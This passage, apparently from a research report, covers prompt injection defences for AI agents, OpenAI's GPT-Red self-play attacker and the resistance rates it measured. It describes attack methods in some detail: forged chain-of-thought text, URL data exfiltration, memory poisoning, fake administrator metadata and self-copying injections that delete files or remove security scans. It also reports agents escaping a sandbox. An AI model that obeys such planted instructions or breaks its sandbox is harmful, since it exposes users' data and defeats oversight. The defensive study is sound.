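But CaMeL cannot do some tasks at all. If a user asks an agent to do whatever the emails from a certain address request, the privileged model cannot write the program because it is not allowed to read the emails. Behuve Research's *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* describes this problem and adds that the quarantined model sometimes lacks the context to find the right piece of data. Tasks of this kind include part of answering a night's worth of email and much of browsing, where the agent has to look at a page before choosing the next click.

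Another group, with 11 authors from organisations including IBM, Google, Microsoft and ETH Zürich, accepted a similar trade-off. Willison (2025) reports in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that the group's designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

Someone also has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and users have to approve whatever the policies don't allow automatically. A user who sees too many requests may start approving all of them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, said he has trouble thinking through such policies himself.

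Some attacks remain possible even with good policies. An email can contain a lie, such as a false meeting time, and the program will pass it on. An injection could also replace Bob's address with that of another person on the trusted list. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a technical weakness. CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, and some of the language's features, such as error handling, make it hard to prove where information can flow.

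CaMeL was not among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Five of those researchers had helped to develop CaMeL, so an adaptive attack on it by an unconnected team would be a useful test.

### OpenAI's own restrictions

OpenAI moved somewhat closer to its critics' position in March 2026. Two of its engineers wrote in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective attacks had come to resemble social engineering. Filters that classify inputs as malicious or harmless usually miss well-developed attacks of this kind, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore wants to limit the harm when an attack succeeds. It still relies heavily on training, and says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses.

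OpenAI uses source-sink analysis to decide where limits are needed. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as an email it reads. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending a message or opening a link. An attack needs both, so OpenAI can leave the source open and put a check on the sink.

Links are a sink because a web address can carry data. If an injection gets the agent to open a web address on the attacker's site with the user's email address written into it, the attacker can read the email address in the site's records. This can happen in the background, for instance when the agent loads an image. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check for this called Safe Url. A separate program collects public web addresses, as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations.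 The agent may open an address automatically only if this program has collected that exact address. Otherwise, ChatGPT tells the agent to try another site or warns the user.

OpenAI chose exact addresses over a list of trusted websites because many trusted sites can redirect visitors elsewhere. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain one user's secrets, though which public address the agent opens could still reveal a little. The check covers only leaks through the address itself. It does not stop a page from misleading the agent, and it would not have stopped the resignation letter, which went out by email.

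Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for users at higher risk, goes further by "deterministically" disabling certain tools that an attacker could use to get data out, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks*. This is the kind of hard boundary Bargury asked for, because an injected prompt cannot make the model use a disabled tool. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* says the setting limits or disables some useful features. Planted text could still distort a summary or recommendation, since doing so doesn't require sending anything out.

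OpenAI also labels some features "Elevated Risk". The labels don't block anything, but they warn users of risks that, according to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations".

OpenAI uses a network policy for its coding agent, Codex, internally. Codex can reach expected destinations, cannot reach forbidden ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. This stops an injection from sending code to an unfamiliar server without approval, but it could still send data through an approved destination. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that if a sandboxed program may send email, an injection can put the data into a plausible message.

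Agents that run all the time can also be attacked through their memory. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* points out that OpenClaw can remember interactions for weeks or months, so an instruction that gets into its memory may take effect long after the email that carried it arrived. In a post on securing persistent agents, OpenAI lists the parts of its own approach: trusted services that control the agent from outside, the Codex sandbox, automatic review, a separate identity for the agent, and records of what it does.

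The first two keep important controls away from the place where the agent runs commands. As OpenClaw's documentation explains, many systems keep the agent's passwords and command line on the same machine under the same account, so an attacker who gains control of one also has the other. If they are separate, a harmful command runs where there are no passwords to steal. The agent can still misuse an account through its legitimate access, so the review has to help prevent this. If the reviewer is a language model, an attacker can try to fool it too. The records help investigators afterwards and may reveal an attack in progress, but they do not block one by themselves.

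OpenAI applied several of these ideas in dots, its always-on consumer agents. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer, users can set rules for what it may do, and a separate check runs before it acts.

### How far the comparison with scams holds

OpenAI argues for these limits by comparing AI agents to customer service staff. A company that lets its staff give refunds knows that some customers will lie, and it doesn't expect staff to spot every lie, so it caps the refunds. The comparison works well here because a cap limits the loss whether the customer has fooled a person or a model.

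The Decoder calls the comparison with scams misleading, and there are good reasons to agree when it comes to how the attacks work. A scam has to be believable, but the forged reasoning in the role confusion experiments did not have to be, because the models seem to have taken it for their own. People are also accountable in a way agents are not. Willison would let a trusted friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it.

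The biggest difference between deceiving an employee and deceiving an agent is scale. A swindler who has fooled one employee has to start again with the next, who may be more careful or may have heard about the trick. Millions of people use agents built on the same model, so an attacker can open an account, test injections privately until one works, and then send it to the other users. Even if it succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, 10 million emails would produce 10,000 victims.

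The agents differ somewhat in use because they have different tasks, tools and memories. The email attack on ChatGPT that researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time with one particular user request, and the rate might have been different with another. But this variation protects agents much less than the differences between people protect people.

Sharing one model also helps the defender. OpenAI can notice an attack on a few users and block it for everyone, while no company can retrain its whole staff overnight. This works best against mass attacks, which leave many traces. An attacker who wants one company's files may need to use a new injection only once, which leaves no wider pattern for OpenAI to notice.

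## GPT-Red and the models trained against it, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an internal model that attacks the company's other models. It is a much stronger attacker than the one OpenAI had trained against Atlas, and it targets email, coding and other tools as well as browsing. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and this time it published figures for both models.

### What GPT-Red can change and see

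In the paper on GPT-Red, OpenAI limits the attacker to changes a real outsider might be able to make. While the defending agent works on a task, GPT-Red may alter one tool response, such as a search result or the body of an email, or a few unprivileged files, such as downloaded market reports. It may not change how a tool works or edit files the agent is supposed to obey, such as a user's standing instructions for a coding agent. Ordinary code and language models check each attack and reject those that break the rules, because GPT-Red could otherwise earn reward by breaking them.

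GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at the place where the attack will go. It also has a tool for querying the defender, so like the Atlas attacker, it can test a draft and revise it after seeing the result. The result often includes how likely the defender was to produce each word, which can show that a failed attack came close. GPT-Red can also write programs that test many variants at once, and in one exercise it found a secret PIN by narrowing down the possibilities with each query.

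OpenAI used an attacker without special training to compare revising an attack after each result with making separate attempts. Revising succeeded more often for the same number of queries, and its advantage grew as the number of queries rose.

### Self-play

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI then trained it by self-play, in which the attacker and its defenders learn at the same time. Each round works as follows:

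1. The training program selects a task, such as a web search or a coding job, and one of the defenders.
2. It selects the place for the attack and gives GPT-Red a goal, for example to make the defender delete a directory or send a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and submits a final version.
4. The program checks the final version. An invalid attack earns no reward.
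5. The program inserts a valid attack into the task, and the defender continues from there.
6. GPT-Red earns reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defender earns reward for ignoring the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender has to finish the task because it could otherwise learn to be safe by doing nothing.

In one of OpenAI's smaller self-play experiments, the attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist its current method, then recovered when the attacker found another. Simple attempts to override earlier instructions appeared early in training, and more elaborate attacks came later.

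When OpenAI used only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. A single trick gets much less reward against many defenders with different strengths, so the attacker has to find each defender's weaknesses. OpenAI checked this by training an attacker against nine fixed defenders and trying the attacks it found for one defender on the other eight. These attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each opponent. Varied attacks are also more useful for training the next model.

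The full run used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI says this made it the largest documented safety training run.

### Fake chain-of-thought attacks

An early version of GPT-Red learned to forge the defender's chain of thought, an attack that Ye and colleagues discovered independently. In OpenAI's example, a search result contains text written like the defender's own reasoning. It includes an invented policy, reasoning about how to comply with it, and finally a command that sends out private data. The defender treats the forged text as its own earlier reasoning and runs the command.

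GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a set of direct injections of this kind, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. These scores don't show whether GPT-5.6 became better at telling its own reasoning from other text or, as Ye and colleagues would expect, only learned to recognise these forgeries by training on GPT-Red's attacks.

### How strong an attacker GPT-Red is

OpenAI used a copy of a public competition held in late 2025 to compare GPT-Red with human attackers. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes the competition, in which human red-teamers wrote injections for a fixed set of scenarios, each with its own tools and a harmful goal. OpenAI removed the human attacks from these scenarios and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. In its post on GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human attackers in 13%.

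These figures count scenarios, so they do not mean that 84% of GPT-Red's individual attempts worked. Some of GPT-Red's advantage came from being able to query the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red did better still, so its training helped too.

The OpenAI researchers caution that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people at red teaming in general, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The competition fixed the scenarios in advance, so people had much less opportunity to do this.

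OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real system, an AI agent that Andon Labs built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to get the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It practised in a simulation, then achieved all three against the live agent with a message whose false metadata made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. An outsider would rarely have such a close simulation to practise on. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and said in July that new safeguards were being tested.

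In another test, GPT-Red attacked the coding agent Codex, running on the smaller model GPT-5.4 mini, in ten tasks that involved stealing data. An ordinary GPT-5.5 with the same tools kept up with GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red continued to make progress. Both attackers could use what they learned in one task in the next, so GPT-Red's lead probably comes from its training.

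### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 in several ways, and the results differ widely because the attacks do.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in the repeated competition | under 4% succeeded, per attempt |
| The original human attacks from the competition | none succeeded, after OpenAI corrected one grading error |
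| The hardest held-out indirect attacks, datasets and domains | the model resisted 50% to 89% |

The 0.05% in the top row is the least relevant to agents because it covers direct attacks, which are typed into the conversation. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives exact rates for indirect attacks on the model's three versions: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. An indirect attack was about 75 times as likely to succeed against Sol as a direct one.

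The human attacks are a fixed collection written against earlier models. Nasr and colleagues showed that a perfect score on such a collection is weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who adapts.

For the tests in the bottom row, OpenAI ranked some of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept some datasets and the whole field of agentic coding out of training. The tests are deliberately difficult, and grading errors make a score of 100% impossible on some of them, so ordinary attacks should not be expected to succeed up to half the time. But GPT-5.6 was much less reliable against stronger attacks and in unfamiliar settings than the 0.05% figure suggests.

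OpenAI also checked whether the model had become safer just by doing less. It reported that normal capabilities were unaffected and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests by default, but its post gave no figures for either claim.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* had criticised the system card for the previous model, GPT-5.5, because its tests covered only known attacks on connectors, the links to services such as email. The new tests were a clear improvement because GPT-Red could write new attacks and adapt them to the model being tested.

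### Why a small success rate matters

Willison's argument about repeated attempts still applies at the rates reported for GPT-5.6. If each attempt has a 4% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.96^50, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so it could overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. If the model has learned to resist one kind of attack completely, 50 versions of that attack will all fail. An attacker who learns from each failure, as GPT-Red does, should do better than the calculation suggests.

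The test also left out system-level safeguards, such as monitors and confirmation prompts, so OpenAI says it overstates how often real attackers would succeed, but has not said by how much. Safeguards can have a large effect. VentureBeat reports that they reduced the success rate per attempt against Anthropic's browser agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, from 31.5% to 0.5%. Even at 0.5%, 50 independent attempts would have a 22% chance of succeeding at least once. But a monitor that notices the early attempts may stop the attacker from making the rest.

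Willison had long doubted that training could contain prompt injection, but he was more positive by mid-2026. On the day the GPT-5.6 system card came out, he wrote that the AI companies' efforts to train their models against injection "do appear effective" in making attacks much harder (Willison, 2026). He based this partly on his own experience and on Irarrázaval's email test, which used an Anthropic model.

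Some of GPT-Red's training tasks used screenshots of web pages with planted text or images, the kind of input the Atlas agent worked from. This training remained useful after OpenAI closed Atlas in August 2026, because the products that replaced Atlas can use a model that has learned to resist these attacks. Protections built into the browser itself, such as a repaired address bar, do not carry over in the same way.

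### Injections that copy themselves

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red-style training had produced prompt injections that copy themselves. Each one makes an agent carry out the attacker's task and repeat the injection somewhere others may read it, such as an email or a file. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI compared this to a computer worm and saw no effects outside simulated tool calls.

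OpenAI made the discovery by giving the attacker the extra goal of making the defender repeat the injection, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese technology news site's report on the disclosure. In the simplest example, a user asks an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and arrange the next session. Text in the email tells the agent to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message. The agent does so, and its reply contains the injection.

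Other attacks did more damage. A false system warning in a dataset led an agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file. Another injection made an agent remove a security scan from the script that builds a program. A series of Slack messages gradually drew a third agent away from its task until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection. GPT-5.5 was the defender in the Slack case, while the email and file examples used research models based on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

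Cross notes that the examples show one agent copying an injection, not a chain of agents infecting each other. In an earlier experiment, described in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a worm called Morris-II that did spread between AI email assistants and extracted confidential data. OpenAI added the finding that an automated attacker can discover self-copying injections against much newer models.

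Such a worm would keep growing only if each infected agent infected more than one other on average. An agent that only replies to the sender can infect at most one, so the worm would not grow. If each agent can write to 100 people whose agents read the message, the worm would grow if more than 1% of the messages succeeded. Limits on bulk email would therefore help even if the model remained equally easy to fool.

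OpenAI has since made self-copying one of GPT-Red's training goals, so future models will see such attacks before release.

### The GPT-6 models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one attack succeeding would fall from 85% to about 10%. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections.

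GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models, followed on 22 September. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives scores of 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna. If these figures are right, they are the average share of individual indirect attacks that each model resisted, so about 2.9% succeeded against Sol. However, Cross took them from a blog's analysis of the system card, in which OpenAI presents the results as a chart. OpenAI says that both new models improved substantially on their predecessors. But the Luna figure would mean that 4.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so either the figure is wrong or OpenAI changed the test.

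Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran the closest thing to an independent test of Astra. It used 1,810 attacks selected from its red-teaming arenas in 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. It worked with OpenAI, which published the results, and tested Astra with safeguards enabled.

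Astra is clearly better on this test too, but the improvement is about threefold instead of eighteenfold. Part of the difference arises because this test counts scenarios instead of attempts. But if the attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt for Astra and 2.1% for Sol, an improvement of only three or four times. A likely reason for the remaining difference is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red's methods, so a test using GPT-Red favours it. Attacks from other sources better indicate what an outsider could achieve.

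Another test in the system card supports this caution. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where messages that appeared to come from other agents urged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of the runs in which it found the board, GPT-6 Sol in 11%, and Astra in none. OpenAI lists this as an alignment test, but instructions planted in what an agent reads are also a prompt injection. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke failures, so 52% is not a typical rate, but it is still high for a model that resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks.

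OpenAI ran further tests on dots, its always-on agents, which use Astra and read new emails without being asked. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, 166 of them attacks by an internal version of GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. GPT-Red then refined individual emails using feedback from the dot, but all 2,638 attempts failed. These attempts were successive versions of only 100 emails, so they are weaker evidence than 2,638 unrelated attacks would be.

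Human testers had more success, finding weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its confirmation policies in response. Some known vulnerabilities remained at launch. OpenAI judged them acceptable because exploiting them usually took a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several services. GPT-Red's email test did not cover attacks that combine several services, the kind of gap its developers had warned about.

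### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025, OpenAI said it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection to a significant extent. Since then, there has been much more evidence of what researchers can do with it than of what criminals have done. In September 2026, for example, Zenity disclosed three flaws that researchers had found in Salesforce's Agentforce. According to Cross, an attacker could plant instructions in a form for potential customers, hijack the agent that read it and steal customer data without anyone clicking on anything. Salesforce had fixed the flaws by August.

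Cross also cites an IBM estimate that the average breach involving prompt injection costs $5.89 million. This suggests that such breaches have occurred, but an average cost does not show how many there were or whether criminals caused them. Other incidents Cross discusses alongside prompt injection had different causes. In January 2026, thieves took $40 million from the cryptocurrency company Step Finance by compromising executives' devices, and no AI agent was involved. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's own security tests used a software flaw to break out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had planted instructions for them.
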